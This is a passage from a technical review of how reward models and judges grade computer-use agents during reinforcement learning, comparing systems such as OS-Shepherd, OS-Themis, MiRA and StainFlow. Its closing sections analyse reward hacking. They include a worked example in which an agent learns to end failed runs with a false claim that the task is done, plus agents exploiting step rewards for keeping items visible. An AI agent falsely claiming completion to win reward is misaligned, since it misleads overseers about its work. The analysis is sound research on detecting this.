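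Before fine-tuning, the small model did worse when given the whole run, probably because its earlier training included few long sequences of detailed screenshots. Fine-tuning on examples generated by GPT-4o fixed this and brought the small model close to GPT-4o's performance. The descriptions of screen changes raised precision by two to four points.

The last column is a fair test on new software, because all the training runs used Chrome. But the same two agents, UI-TARS and Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced both the training runs and the OSWorld test runs. Only the web column tests the grader on other agents.

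The more precise grader also produced a better agent. On OSWorld's VS Code tasks, GRPO training raised an agent's success rate from 13.0% to 34.8% with the World State Model as the grader, but lowered it to 11.6% with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been trained for grading. The percentages imply a set of 23 tasks, so the gain is about five tasks.

ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2, an agent from 2025, to grade its own runs. The agent receives the full text history and the last five screenshots and returns a score. ByteDance prepared it for grading with annotated examples and reinforcement learning on single verdicts, then used its scores to train it on open-ended web tasks that had no checker or reference answer.

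The reward model's F1 score was 83.8% on 300 human-labelled runs. That score is little help in judging how often the model marks failed runs as successes, because a grader that accepted every run would score about the same on a set where 72% of runs succeeded. The developers found a fairly high rate of these false successes. Even so, benchmark scores rose during training, and a manual inspection found no substantial reward hacking.

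They suggest that a failed run often contains many correct steps, and that rewarding those helps more than rewarding the wrong ones hurts. This is plausible on average, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that the grader always misses. Self-grading adds to this risk, because an agent that misreads a dialog while working may misread it again while grading.

### Grading from video alone

False claims in an agent's text can mislead a grader that reads it. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ExeVRM, which avoids this problem by taking only the instruction and a video with one screenshot per action as input.

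They trained it on about 53,000 runs. About 23,000 were attempts by 30 agents at OSWorld tasks, labelled by the benchmark's checkers. The rest came from two collections of mostly successful runs, so the team had to create failures. They showed GPT-5.2 part of a successful recording and asked it to write a plausible instruction that the recording did not fulfil. For example, a recording of someone marking Lowell's March invoice as paid becomes a failure when paired with an instruction about the April invoice.

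Long, detailed videos can exceed a graphics card's memory, so the system drops large uniform areas within a frame and any patch that is almost identical to the last version it kept. This let the team train on 720p video instead of 360p, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%.

ExeVRM reached that 84.7% accuracy on 789 test runs, about half of them successful, and recognized 87.7% of the successful ones. Its base model scored 67.7% without the reward training, GPT-5.2 scored 75.0% and ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro 80.3%. But on the part of the test with OSWorld runs by real agents, Seed-2.0 Pro scored 85.1% and ExeVRM 82.5%, a difference of about five runs. ExeVRM's overall lead comes from the other parts, where the failures are largely runs paired with the wrong instruction, like those in its training data. Real agents also fail in other ways, such as stopping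 one step early.

Like WebJudge, ExeVRM also never sees the agent's closing answer, so it cannot properly grade tasks that ask a question.

### A prompted alternative

*OS-Themis*, also from March 2026, argues that the data for trained graders is expensive to build and that these graders do badly in unfamiliar environments. It uses a prompted judge instead, in which one model selects the milestones, a second checks each one, a third looks for gaps in the evidence, and a fourth gives the verdict.

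With Qwen3-VL-235B in all four roles, the grader's verdicts matched those of the benchmarks' checkers on 88.0% of 1,409 runs, with 92.8% precision. Removing the third role lowered precision to 85.7%. Removing the fourth role and requiring every milestone to pass lowered recall on successful runs to 5%, because successful runs often include a failed intermediate step.

They also trained two phone agents with GRPO on 96 generated tasks, using different graders. The table shows the agents' success rates on AndroidWorld:

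| Grader used in training | 4B agent | 8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent's trained grader | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI's judge, Qwen3-VL-235B | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.3% | 54.7% |

SEAgent's grader was trained on desktop Chrome, so its weaker result on phones fits the objection about unfamiliar environments. But it also used an older base model than OS-Themis, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. SEAgent's grader did about as well as ZeroGUI's judge, which used a model more than 30 times larger, coming out ahead with one agent and behind with the other.

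OS-Themis also helped in choosing examples to imitate. Its developers collected 15,110 phone runs and fine-tuned the same two models on those OS-Themis accepted, which raised their success rates by 6.9 and 5.0 points. Fine-tuning on all the runs made both models worse.

### OS-Shepherd

In July 2026, Sun and colleagues released OS-Shepherd, two open reward models with 9 and 35 billion parameters, along with the OSReward benchmark. To get enough labels, they used model judges instead of people.

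The runs came from agents from five model families, working on the web, Windows, macOS, Ubuntu and Android. Several strong judges graded the runs, using different selections of screenshots, and produced 321,631 verdicts. A run stayed in the set only if the judges were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest disagreed. About 85% of the runs passed this filter. The final set has about 70,000 runs, which yield about 96,600 training examples because many runs appear twice with different answer formats. About 59% of the examples are successes.

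Each example includes a judge's written explanation. Most of these explanations came from Gemini 3.1 Pro because mixing several judges' styles made early training unstable.

The team first fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models to reproduce the explanations and verdicts. The fine-tuned 9B model still accepted too many false successes, so they collected about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes, for reinforcement learning. The model's default verdict on these runs was wrong, but sampling with some randomness sometimes produced the right one, which gave the mixture of right and wrong verdicts that GRPO needs.

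A correct verdict earned a reward of 1, a wrong one 0.1 and a badly formatted answer 0. If two of eight verdicts are correct and all eight are well formatted, the correct ones each get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

The table compares the models with their untrained versions on OSReward's human labels:

| Model | Full set: success recall | Full set: fail recall | Hard set: success recall | Hard set: fail recall | Hard set: balanced accuracy |
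|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9% | 59.9% | 97.7% | 14.1% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 92.4% | 74.5% | 83.7% | 36.9% | 60.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0% | 86.2% | 68.6% | 60.1% | 64.3% |

On the hard set, the 9B model caught 114 of 198 failures after training, up from 28, but recognised only 57 of 86 successes, down from 84. Much of the change therefore came from stricter grading, and balanced accuracy rose by only six points. Sun and colleagues report that fine-tuning produced most of the accuracy gain, while reinforcement learning mainly raised recall on failures and lowered it on successes.

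This trade-off is still useful for training. If an agent succeeded in one attempt out of ten and the recalls measured on the full set still held, 41% of the runs that OS-Shepherd-9B rewarded would be real successes, compared with 22% for the untrained model and 48% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The larger model was little better than the 9B model, leading by 2.4 points of balanced accuracy on the hard set and trailing slightly on the full set.

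### The cost of 51,200 verdicts

Sun and colleagues give the example of a modest training run with 200 updates, each using 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task. That requires 200 × 16 × 16 = 51,200 verdicts. The table uses the price of grading OSReward's 1,019 runs to estimate the cost:

| Grader | Price for 1,019 runs | Cost of 51,200 verdicts | Balanced accuracy, full set | Balanced accuracy, hard set |
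|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86.04 | About $4,300 | 90.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | About $2,300 | 89.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | About $101 | 88.2% | 65.2% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | About $68 | 86.3% | 61.9% |

Sun and colleagues round the cost for Opus to about $4,000. Either way, OS-Shepherd-9B is roughly 60 times cheaper than Opus and 30 times cheaper than GPT-5.5.

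OS-Shepherd-9B compares much less favourably with Gemini 3 Flash, which costs about $33 more but has higher balanced accuracy on both sets. OS-Shepherd-9B has higher plain accuracy on the hard set (60.2% against 57.0%), but that measure favours strict graders on this set. Its strictness can still be useful, because it accepts 14% of failed runs on the full set, while Gemini 3 Flash accepts 20%. Developers can also run the open model on their own hardware and retrain it.

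The $68 excludes the cost of building the model. At GPT-5.5's average price per verdict, the 321,631 labels would have cost about $14,000, enough to grade six of these training runs with GPT-5.5 directly. The actual cost was probably lower, because many of the labelled runs were short. Developers can avoid this expense by downloading the finished model, but they may have to pay it if they need a grader for very different software.

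### Inherited errors

The main objection to this method is that a model trained on judges' labels can inherit the errors those judges share. The agreement filter removes runs on which the judges disagree, but if they all wrongly accept a failed run, it enters the training set as a success. Even among the strongest judges, wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections by about two to one, so most of the remaining label errors are probably wrong acceptances too. Reinforcement learning does not correct these errors, because its rewards come from the same labels. The filter also discards many of the ambiguous runs that the model most needs in training.

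Some results suggest that the labels limit what the model can learn. On the hard set, OS-Shepherd-9B's balanced accuracy is almost the same as that of Gemini 3.1 Pro (61.6%), the judge whose explanations it mostly imitated. A model four times the size also does only slightly better, though both results could have other causes.

The risk is greater when all the labels come from one judge, because there are no disagreements between judges to help filter out wrong labels. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter grader for web agents trained on 12,500 runs labelled by GPT-4.1. SEAgent gives better protection by discarding verdicts that contradict a checker, but this works only on tasks that have one. Prompted judges are also at risk, and the OS-Themis paper warns that the system's four roles may reinforce one another's biases.

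The results on OSReward, a benchmark labelled by people, show that OS-Shepherd did not simply copy the judges' leniency. The 9B model's fail recall on the full set rose from 59.9% to 86.0%.

Sun and colleagues also compared OS-Shepherd's verdicts with those of the hand-written checkers for OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena. Checkers also make errors, but these tend to differ from judges' errors, so the comparison is a partly independent test. The training set contained no tasks or runs from the three benchmarks. The OS-Shepherd models agreed with the checkers more often than any other open model on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, and were close to the best commercial judges on WebArena. They beat the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on all three.

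General-purpose Qwen models remained lenient at every size from 30 to 397 billion parameters, so the improvement came from training, not scale. On WebArena, where most runs fail, the untrained 9B model was less accurate than a grader that rejects every run.

As on the hard set, training mainly made OS-Shepherd stricter. Across the three benchmarks, it caught more failures but recognised slightly fewer successes, and balanced accuracy stayed roughly flat. The benchmarks also tested it more on new tasks than on new software, because its phone data came from a collection built around AndroidWorld and its Ubuntu machines extended existing setups, including OSWorld's.

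All these tests used recorded runs. Sun and colleagues did not train an agent with OS-Shepherd as the reward, so the tests do not measure how accurate it remains when an agent learns to produce whatever it accepts.

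## Rewarding intermediate steps in long tasks

OS-Shepherd and most other graders give one verdict per run. On long tasks this causes trouble even if every verdict is correct.

A weak agent rarely succeeds at a long task. If it succeeds 5% of the time, about 66% of GRPO groups of eight attempts contain no success and give no training signal. A group would need 45 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success. *ARBOR* (2026) describes the same problem in search agents, which answer questions by searching repeatedly. When all the runs in a group end alike, an outcome reward doesn't reflect differences in how well the agent searched.

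Even a success does not show which of its actions helped. Working this out is known as credit assignment. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, write the training update as

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | history) · Aₜ ]

J is the expected reward, and ∇log π is the change to the model that makes action aₜ more probable. The advantage Aₜ sets the size and direction of that change. With only an outcome reward, Aₜ is the same at every step, so training on a successful 50-step run reinforces the useless steps along with the useful ones. In a failed run, 49 good steps get the same negative advantage as the one click that caused the failure.

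Some agents are still trained on outcomes alone. *OpenWebRL* gives a web agent one reward per run: positive if the run succeeds in the right format, negative if it ends after repeated format errors, and zero otherwise. This method is simple and avoids errors in scoring individual steps.

### Estimating success from the current screen

A value function V(s) estimates the chance that the agent will complete the task from state s. A change in this estimate shows whether an action helped. Suppose V is 0.5 when the Lowell workbook is open and falls to 0.1 after the agent marks the April invoice as paid. That step gets an advantage of about −0.4, whatever happens later. The developer doesn't need to label individual steps, because the value function learns from the outcomes of earlier runs.

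DigiRL, a 2024 system for training phone agents, used two value functions, one for the whole instruction and one for the current step. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) re-ran DigiRL with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite. The model completed 33.3% of the tasks, compared with 30.9% after imitation learning alone, a gain of four tasks.

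*Digi-Q* (2025) instead learns a Q-function, which estimates the chance of success after a given action in a given state. The usual training method moves each estimate towards the estimate one step later, but with large models this takes a lot of compute and can fail. Digi-Q therefore fine-tunes a vision-language model to detect the parts of the screen that actions change, freezes it, and trains a smaller Q-function on its output using recorded runs. The policy then proposes several actions for each screen and learns from the one with the highest estimate.

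A value function learns from the same rare successes as the agent, so its early estimates may be poor. Wang and colleagues tested this with their training method, MiRA. When MiRA relied only on one-step value estimates, the agent's success rate fell from about 31% to 25% early in training, then recovered to over 37%. Mixing in the actual results of the runs prevented the drop.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

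A developer who already knows what progress looks like can reward it directly. The danger is that the agent will learn to collect those rewards instead of finishing the task. Potential-based shaping avoids this by rewarding changes in progress:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r is the original reward, s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and the potential Φ measures how far through the task a state is. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

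Suppose a shortened Lowell task has three steps: open the workbook (Φ = 0.3), mark the invoice as paid (Φ = 0.6) and export the PDF, which ends the task and earns a reward of 1. The potential is 0 at the start and again at the end, and γ is 0.9. The direct run then earns these shaping rewards:

- Opening the workbook: 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = +0.27
- Marking the invoice: 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.24
- Exporting the PDF: 0.9 × 0 − 0.6 = −0.60

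After discounting, they add up to 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.24 − 0.81 × 0.60 = 0, so the agent gets the same total credit, but earlier. The table compares this with a plain bonus of 0.3 each time the agent opens the workbook or marks the invoice.

| Run | Task reward alone | With shaping | With plain bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 3 steps | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.38 |
| Closes and reopens the workbook once, 5 steps | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.42 |
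| Opens and closes the workbook for 30 steps | 0 | 0 | 1.51 |

The plain bonus reverses the order, so the agent that never touches the invoice earns the most. With shaping, closing the workbook takes back what opening it earned. In general, the terms for all the intermediate states cancel, and a run of T steps gains

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential Φ depends only on the state and is 0 at the end of every run, it adds the same total reward to all runs from the same start, so the best policy stays the best. If Φ were still 0.6 at the end, an agent that marked the invoice and stopped would keep some of the credit.

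Giving each milestone bonus only once would stop the agent from repeating a step to collect its bonus again. But it could still change which policy is best, because a route that reliably reaches the early milestones could get more total reward than one that finishes the task more often.

Shaping has no effect if the developer adds it to the score for the whole run. All the runs in a GRPO group start from the same state, so shaping adds the same constant to each score, which GRPO then subtracts. Shaping helps only if the training method gives each step its own advantage.

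### Milestones as a measure of progress

In practice, nobody knows the right Φ for thousands of office tasks. MiRA learns one from milestones, or subgoals. OSWorld 2.0's checkpoints are similar, but there the checkers test them only at the end. MiRA works as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of K subgoals for each task.
2. Agents attempt 1,237 tasks, and Gemini marks the step at which each subgoal was complete.
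3. Each step of a successful run gets a progress label between 0 and 1. The label rises in a straight line from one subgoal to the next and reaches 1 at the end of the run.
4. A Gemma model learns to predict these labels from the goal, the actions so far and the current page.
5. During training, each step earns α[P(s′) − P(s)] on top of the outcome reward, where P is the predicted progress and α is a weight.

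This resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee. The formula leaves out γ, the model keeps changing during training, and progress ends at 1 instead of returning to 0. As a result, a failed run that stops at a predicted progress of 0.67 can keep about two-thirds of the available shaping reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up strict shaping for a learnable alternative.

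On WebArena-Lite, MiRA raised the Gemma model's success rate from 30.9% after imitation learning to 43.0%. Without the progress model, training levelled off at about 35%, so the milestones accounted for roughly 13 more solved tasks. The gain was uneven, and on the 26 map tasks MiRA only matched WebRL and solved one fewer than DigiRL.

The subgoals are useful for measuring progress but don't reliably show whether a run succeeded. Only 60% of successful runs completed every subgoal, because some took another route, and 21% of the runs that completed every subgoal failed. Still, successful runs usually completed a larger share of their subgoals than failed ones (an AUROC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). These figures may be optimistic, because the runs came from an agent trained with MiRA to reach such subgoals.

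MiRA also changed how the agent failed. The share of runs that got stuck midway fell from about 33% to 21%, but the share that stopped with a wrong result rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues see this shift as progress because the agent now gets to the end. They blame the rise partly on the outcome grader, which often accepted a run for reaching the right page and didn't check the answer.

*StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested two later milestone methods on the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld. ADMIRE takes its milestones from the agent's own successful runs, and OS-Themis selects them with the multi-role judge described earlier. In both cases, a milestone step earned a reward of 1 and any other step earned 0. Outcome-only training reached 54.3%, ADMIRE 57.8% and OS-Themis 60.3%.

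Under both methods, fewer than two in five steps of a successful run counted as milestones. The clicks between milestones received no reward, even when the agent needed them to reach the next one. A milestone list may also miss a legitimate route, such as finding a file through search instead of opening its folder.

### Graders for single steps

Another approach is to grade every action. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae et al., 2025) trained a reward model to do this for web agents. Human experts recorded how to complete each task, and GPT-4o turned each recording into a checklist. For each step, the expert's action served as the good example. After a filter removed some valid alternatives, up to five different actions proposed by other models served as bad examples.

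When grading a new task, Web-Shepherd writes its own checklist of L items, then estimates whether each item is done or in progress:

r = (1/L) Σ [ P(yes) + 0.5 · P(in progress) ]

Suppose the Lowell checklist has three items, with "yes" counting as 1 and "in progress" as 0.5. For marking the invoice, the model assigns a 90% probability to "yes" and 10% to "in progress", so the item scores 0.95. For saving the workbook, it assigns 60% to "in progress", so the item scores 0.30. The PDF item scores 0. The step's score is the average of the three, (0.95 + 0.30 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42.

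Kim and colleagues used these scores to choose actions, not to train an agent. At each step, a GPT-4o mini agent proposed five actions and carried out the one that Web-Shepherd rated highest. The agent's success rate on WebArena-Lite rose from 23.6% to 34.5%. This result doesn't show that training on the scores would improve on outcome-only training. Training on them could work less well than using them to choose actions, because an agent can learn to exploit Web-Shepherd's mistakes.

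Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Shepherd*, did use a step grader in training. People labelled 52,000 phone actions as helping or not helping the task, and GPT-4o wrote explanations for the labels. Half the actions came from AndroidWorld and half from a large collection of recorded phone use. The reward model, built on the 7-billion-parameter agent UI-TARS-1.5, sees the instruction, the screenshot and the action. At each step the agent earns

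rₜ = w_p · (step grade) + w_f · (format score)

where w_p and w_f are weights. Chen and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, an older method that uses a value function and can therefore handle a different reward at every step. The agent's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 32.8% to 40.5%, compared with 37.0% for PPO with an outcome reward. That is a lead of about four tasks. The step grader also had an advantage, because half of its human labels came from the environment used for the test.

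*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) grades steps with a prompted judge, so it needs no labels. The agent first works on live websites and saves every situation it meets, including those in failed runs. For each saved situation, it then proposes several actions without carrying them out. The judge sees a screenshot with the proposed click's target marked and decides whether the action would advance the task. GRPO compares the proposals for the same situation with one another, so each comparison covers a single step.

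He and colleagues compared this judge with a rule that accepts only actions matching those in a successful run. To favour the rule, they trained every version only on situations from successful runs. The untrained agent scored 27.5% on WebVoyager tasks. Training with the rule raised this to 34.7%, and training with the judge raised it to 36.6% when the judge was Qwen3-VL-4B and 36.8% when it was GPT-5 mini. The judge did only slightly better than the rule, but it can also grade situations for which no successful run exists.

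*OpAgent* (2026) uses a rule-based decision tree to check whether each step worked as a valid action, while WebJudge grades the whole run.

### Judging a step by what came later

All three graders score an action before seeing what it leads to. This is necessary when the scores are used to choose the next action, but in training it can lead to wrong scores. A click on an invoice row may look right until a later screenshot shows that the row belongs to April. Two systems from 2026 therefore score actions only after the run is over.

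StainFlow follows the things that matter to the task, which Hao and colleagues call entities. For the Lowell invoice, these might be the "paid" status and the new PDF. A vision-language model lists them from the instruction, then looks for each one in every screenshot. Each entity carries a mark, called a stain, that is strong when the entity is visible and fades when it is not:

sₜ = c if the entity is visible, and γ · sₜ₋₁ if it is not

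Here c is the model's confidence that it sees the entity. The fading factor γ is 0.8 for lasting things, such as the open application, and 0.5 for everything else. When a mark is strong or has changed, the model gathers related screenshots from anywhere in the run and decides whether that step made new progress. The step's reward is

r = 0.4 · p + 0.6 · k

where p is the weighted average of the marks, and k is 1 if the model confirmed new progress and 0 if not.

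Suppose the agent types "paid" and the model detects the new status with 95% confidence. The PDF doesn't exist yet, so with equal weights p is 0.475, and the reward for the step is 0.4 × 0.475 + 0.6 = 0.79. If the agent then opens a menu that covers the cell, the first mark drops to 0.475, p falls to about 0.24, and the reward for that step is less than 0.10.

With the published settings, any change in a mark, even ordinary fading, qualifies a step for checking. Nearly every step after an entity appears therefore qualifies, so most of the filtering happens in the model's final decision.

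Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on AndroidWorld tasks and tested it on the same kinds of task with different details. StainFlow reached 60.3% with a 9-billion-parameter judge and 62.3% with a 27-billion-parameter one, compared with 54.3% for outcome-only training. It led OS-Themis by about two tasks with either judge.

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, divide the run according to what the agent was trying to do. The method needs no trained grader. It prompts Qwen3.6-27B to do the following:

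1. Read the instruction and the agent's written responses, and split the run into consecutive groups of steps, each with one subgoal.
2. Work out what each group should achieve if it is to help with the task.
3. Label each action in a group for how well it worked and how much it contributed, using the group's screenshots and later actions.
4. Label each group in the same way, then review the labels in light of the whole run.

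A fixed table turns the labels into scores. An action that worked scores 1.0 if it was a milestone, 0.8 if useful and efficient, 0.6 if useful but inefficient, 0.4 if exploratory, 0.2 if redundant and 0 if harmful. A partly successful action scores at most 0.4, and a failed one scores 0. The process reward is the action's score multiplied by its group's score, so a perfectly executed step towards the wrong subgoal gets a low reward.

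Both StainFlow and this method then add the process reward to the GRPO advantage:

Aᵢ,ₜ = (Rᵢ − μ_R) / σ_R + 0.5 · (rᵢ,ₜ − μ_r) / σ_r

The first term is the usual outcome advantage of run i. The second term compares step t with every step of every run in the group. If all eight runs fail, the first term is zero, but the second still gives a signal.

Shang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on three OSWorld applications with 140 tasks in total. Averaged over three runs, its success rate was 22.6% before training, 30.4% with outcome rewards alone and 34.5% with process rewards added. The gain from adding process rewards equals about six of the 140 tasks.

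### Two schemes on the same run

The table applies MiRA and the adaptive-group method to a successful Lowell run with a short detour. For MiRA, the subgoals are to mark the invoice, save the workbook and save the PDF. Its rewards leave out the weight α and are calculated as if the progress model predicted its labels exactly. The adaptive-group method divides the steps into 1–3, 4–6 and 7–8, and the middle group scores 0.6 because it was useful but inefficient. The last column is calculated as if this run were the only success in eight attempts, and as if process rewards across all eight had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

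| Step | MiRA: progress | MiRA: reward | Adaptive groups: action × group | Adaptive groups: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scroll to Lowell's March row | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80 | +3.15 |
| 2. Click the status cell | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80 | +3.15 |
| 3. Type "paid" and press Enter | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.00 | +3.48 |
| 4. Open the Insert menu by mistake | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | +2.01 |
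| 5. Close the menu | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | +2.01 |
| 6. Save the workbook | 0.67 | 0.11 | 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.60 | +2.81 |
| 7. Choose the March invoice for export | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80 | +3.15 |
| 8. Save the PDF in Documents | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.00 | +3.48 |

MiRA gives the mistaken menu click as much credit as typing "paid" because progress rises evenly between subgoals. It can still favour efficient runs. If the agent had saved the workbook straight after step 3, the save alone would have earned 0.33.

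The adaptive-group method identifies the detour, but it also marks down the good save in step 6 because the two are in the same group. The detour still gets an advantage of +2.01. When successes are rare, the outcome term is so large that the process reward only reduces the credit for useless steps. If seven of the eight attempts had succeeded and the process averages were the same, the outcome term would be +0.38, and the detour would get about −0.26.

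Process rewards make the biggest difference in failed runs. Suppose another attempt did steps 1–3 equally well but never saved the workbook. With outcome rewards alone, typing "paid" would get an advantage of −0.38. If that step again earned a process reward of 1.00, its advantage would rise to +0.46.

### How large the gains are

Four of these methods have a direct comparison with outcome-only training:

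| Method | Source of the step scores | Test | Outcome only | With step rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Shepherd | Model trained on human labels | AndroidWorld | 37.0% | 40.5% | 4 tasks of 116 |
| MiRA | Model trained on Gemini's labels | WebArena-Lite | About 35% | 43.0% | 13 tasks of 165 |
| StainFlow | Prompted Qwen3.5-27B | AndroidWorld | 54.3% | 62.3% | 9 tasks of 116 |
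| Adaptive groups | Prompted Qwen3.6-27B | OSWorld, three applications | 30.4% | 34.5% | 6 tasks of 140 |

All four gains are positive, which is reasonable evidence that step rewards help agents of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The size of the gains is much less certain. Changing the random seed alone moved one agent's AndroidWorld score by almost seven points, so the GUI-Shepherd result could be mostly noise. In the experiment by Shang and colleagues, the single-run scores were three to six points higher than the three-run averages, so a single run can be misleading.

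The comparisons also don't separate the effect of more frequent feedback from the effect of added information. Step rewards include information from people or a larger model that the outcome-only agent never receives. Some of MiRA's gain may come from information about websites that Gemini supplied.

### When step rewards fail to help

Some step graders made little difference or did harm. Shang and colleagues also trained an agent with step rewards from SeekJudge. It scored 41.1% on the presentation program Impress, slightly below the 41.6% for outcome-only training, and was only one point ahead over all three applications. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to choose among a GPT-4o agent's proposed actions, which lowered the agent's success rate from 31.5% to 26.7%. When the same grader chose for a weaker agent, the success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.8% if the grader had no checklist and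 rose slightly to 24.2% if it had one.

One objection is that step labels are subjective. Opening the wrong menu may be a mistake, or a sensible way to learn where a command is. Chen and colleagues let annotators mark actions as "unsure" and discarded those actions, so their reward model never learned from the hardest cases. When experts checked 100 labels from each source, 98% of the human labels were right, compared with 86% to 92% of GPT-4o's. The reward model trained on human labels was also the most accurate, but using it to choose actions led to only two to three more completed tasks than using the versions trained on GPT-4o's labels.

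Step graders also make many mistakes. On CUARewardBench's labelled steps, the adaptive-group method was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 77.7% for GPT-5. Finding the errors in a full run is harder. On CUAStepBench, which labels every step, the method found 57% of the errors, but about 70% of the steps it flagged were fine. Kim and colleagues describe typical problems, such as a low score for scrolling just before the needed information appears, or a checklist that requires a filter the website doesn't have.

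Training can tolerate some of these errors. In the PRO-CUA experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B gave an average reward above 0.7 and GPT-5 mini about 0.5, but the resulting agents were equally good. He et al. attribute this to GRPO, which compares actions within a group, so leniency towards all of them cancels out. The comparison does not remove errors that favour a particular wrong action.

Frequent rewards also give an agent more to exploit. StainFlow gives a step up to 0.4 just for having the right things visible, so an agent could gain reward by keeping the invoice on the screen. When Hao and colleagues rewarded steps for visibility alone, failed runs averaged 0.62 per step, and the agent's success rate was only 56.0%. The adaptive-group method divides the run using the agent's own account, so if that account is misleading, a detour could go unnoticed inside a useful group.

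The outcome reward limits the effect of a grader's mistakes as long as some attempts in a group succeed. Hao and colleagues tried four weights for the step rewards, from 0.1 to 1.5, and got the best result with 0.5. When every attempt in a group fails, the agent learns only from the step rewards. It needs them most in these groups, but the outcome reward can't correct the grader's mistakes there.

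## Watching for reward hacking and drift during training

A test set measures a grader's accuracy on existing runs. Training produces new runs and makes the kinds the grader accepts more common, including those it accepts by mistake. The grader can therefore become less accurate during training even if its weights and prompt stay the same. Whether this happens depends on what causes its mistakes.

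### Random mistakes and mistakes an agent can learn

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share p of its runs, and the grader has success recall s and fail recall f. The average reward is the share of runs that are accepted successes plus the share that are accepted failures:

average reward = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − f) = (1 − f) + J·p, where J = s + f − 1

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) derives the same relation for a judge that sees only the final screenshot.

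If s and f stay the same whatever the agent does, the agent can raise its average reward only by raising p. Grading mistakes then weaken the signal, but average reward still rises with p as long as J is above zero. J is the gap between the average rewards of successful and failed runs. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts every run or tosses a coin.

The recalls that Sun and colleagues measured for OSReward give these values:

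| Judge | J on the full set | J on the hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.911 + 0.889 − 1 = 0.80 | 0.698 + 0.697 − 1 = 0.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.998 + 0.463 − 1 = 0.46 | 0.988 + 0.015 − 1 = 0.003 |

Training takes more computing time when J is low. If the grader accepts a share q of all runs, the number of runs needed for an equally clear signal is roughly proportional to q(1 − q)/J². For an agent that succeeds one time in ten, training would take about 2.7 times as many runs with Opus as with a perfect grader, and about 13 times as many with Qwen. On runs like those in the hard set, it would take about 16 times as many with Opus, and Qwen's verdicts would be almost worthless.

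Sumyk and Kosovan correct for random mistakes by replacing each verdict r with (r − (1 − f))/J, which equals the true success rate on average. When they trained agents with PPO, the correction raised success on three desktop benchmarks by an average of 5.1 points over raw verdicts. It would have no effect in GRPO if the same error rates applied to every run in a group, because GRPO's scaling of rewards within the group cancels it out. The correction also assumes that s and f stay fixed, but Sumyk and Kosovan warn that both values may shift as the agent improves.

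Now suppose the mistakes follow a behaviour. A judge rejects 95% of failed Lowell runs that end without comment, but accepts half of those that end with "Marked as paid and saved the PDF". It accepts 90% of good runs. The untrained agent succeeds in 10% of its runs and makes the false claim after 10% of its failures. The table shows two ways it could change:

| | True success | Failures with a false claim | Judged success | Fail recall | J |
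|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 18% | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| Agent learns to claim completion | 10% | 100% | 54% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Agent learns the task | 55% | 10% | 54% | 90.5% | 0.81 |

Both changes triple the reward, but one requires only an extra sentence. If tested on OSReward before training, this judge would have scored about as high as Opus.

GRPO reinforces a behaviour if the runs that contain it earn more than the group's average. Here, a failed run with a false claim earns 0.50 on average and the group averages 0.18, so training encourages the claim. If the agent already succeeded in 80% of its runs, the group would average 0.74 and training would discourage the claim. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the agent can rarely do, where there are few real successes to raise the group's average.

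### Training curves from GUI agents

The most detailed GUI evidence comes from Wan and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-VL-8B on OSWorld tasks with different graders and also ran OSWorld's own checkers on every training run. One grader was CUAJudge, a prompted judge that picks out key screenshots and grades the whole run. The table shows the change in pass rates over 75 training steps, in percentage points averaged over three sets of tasks.

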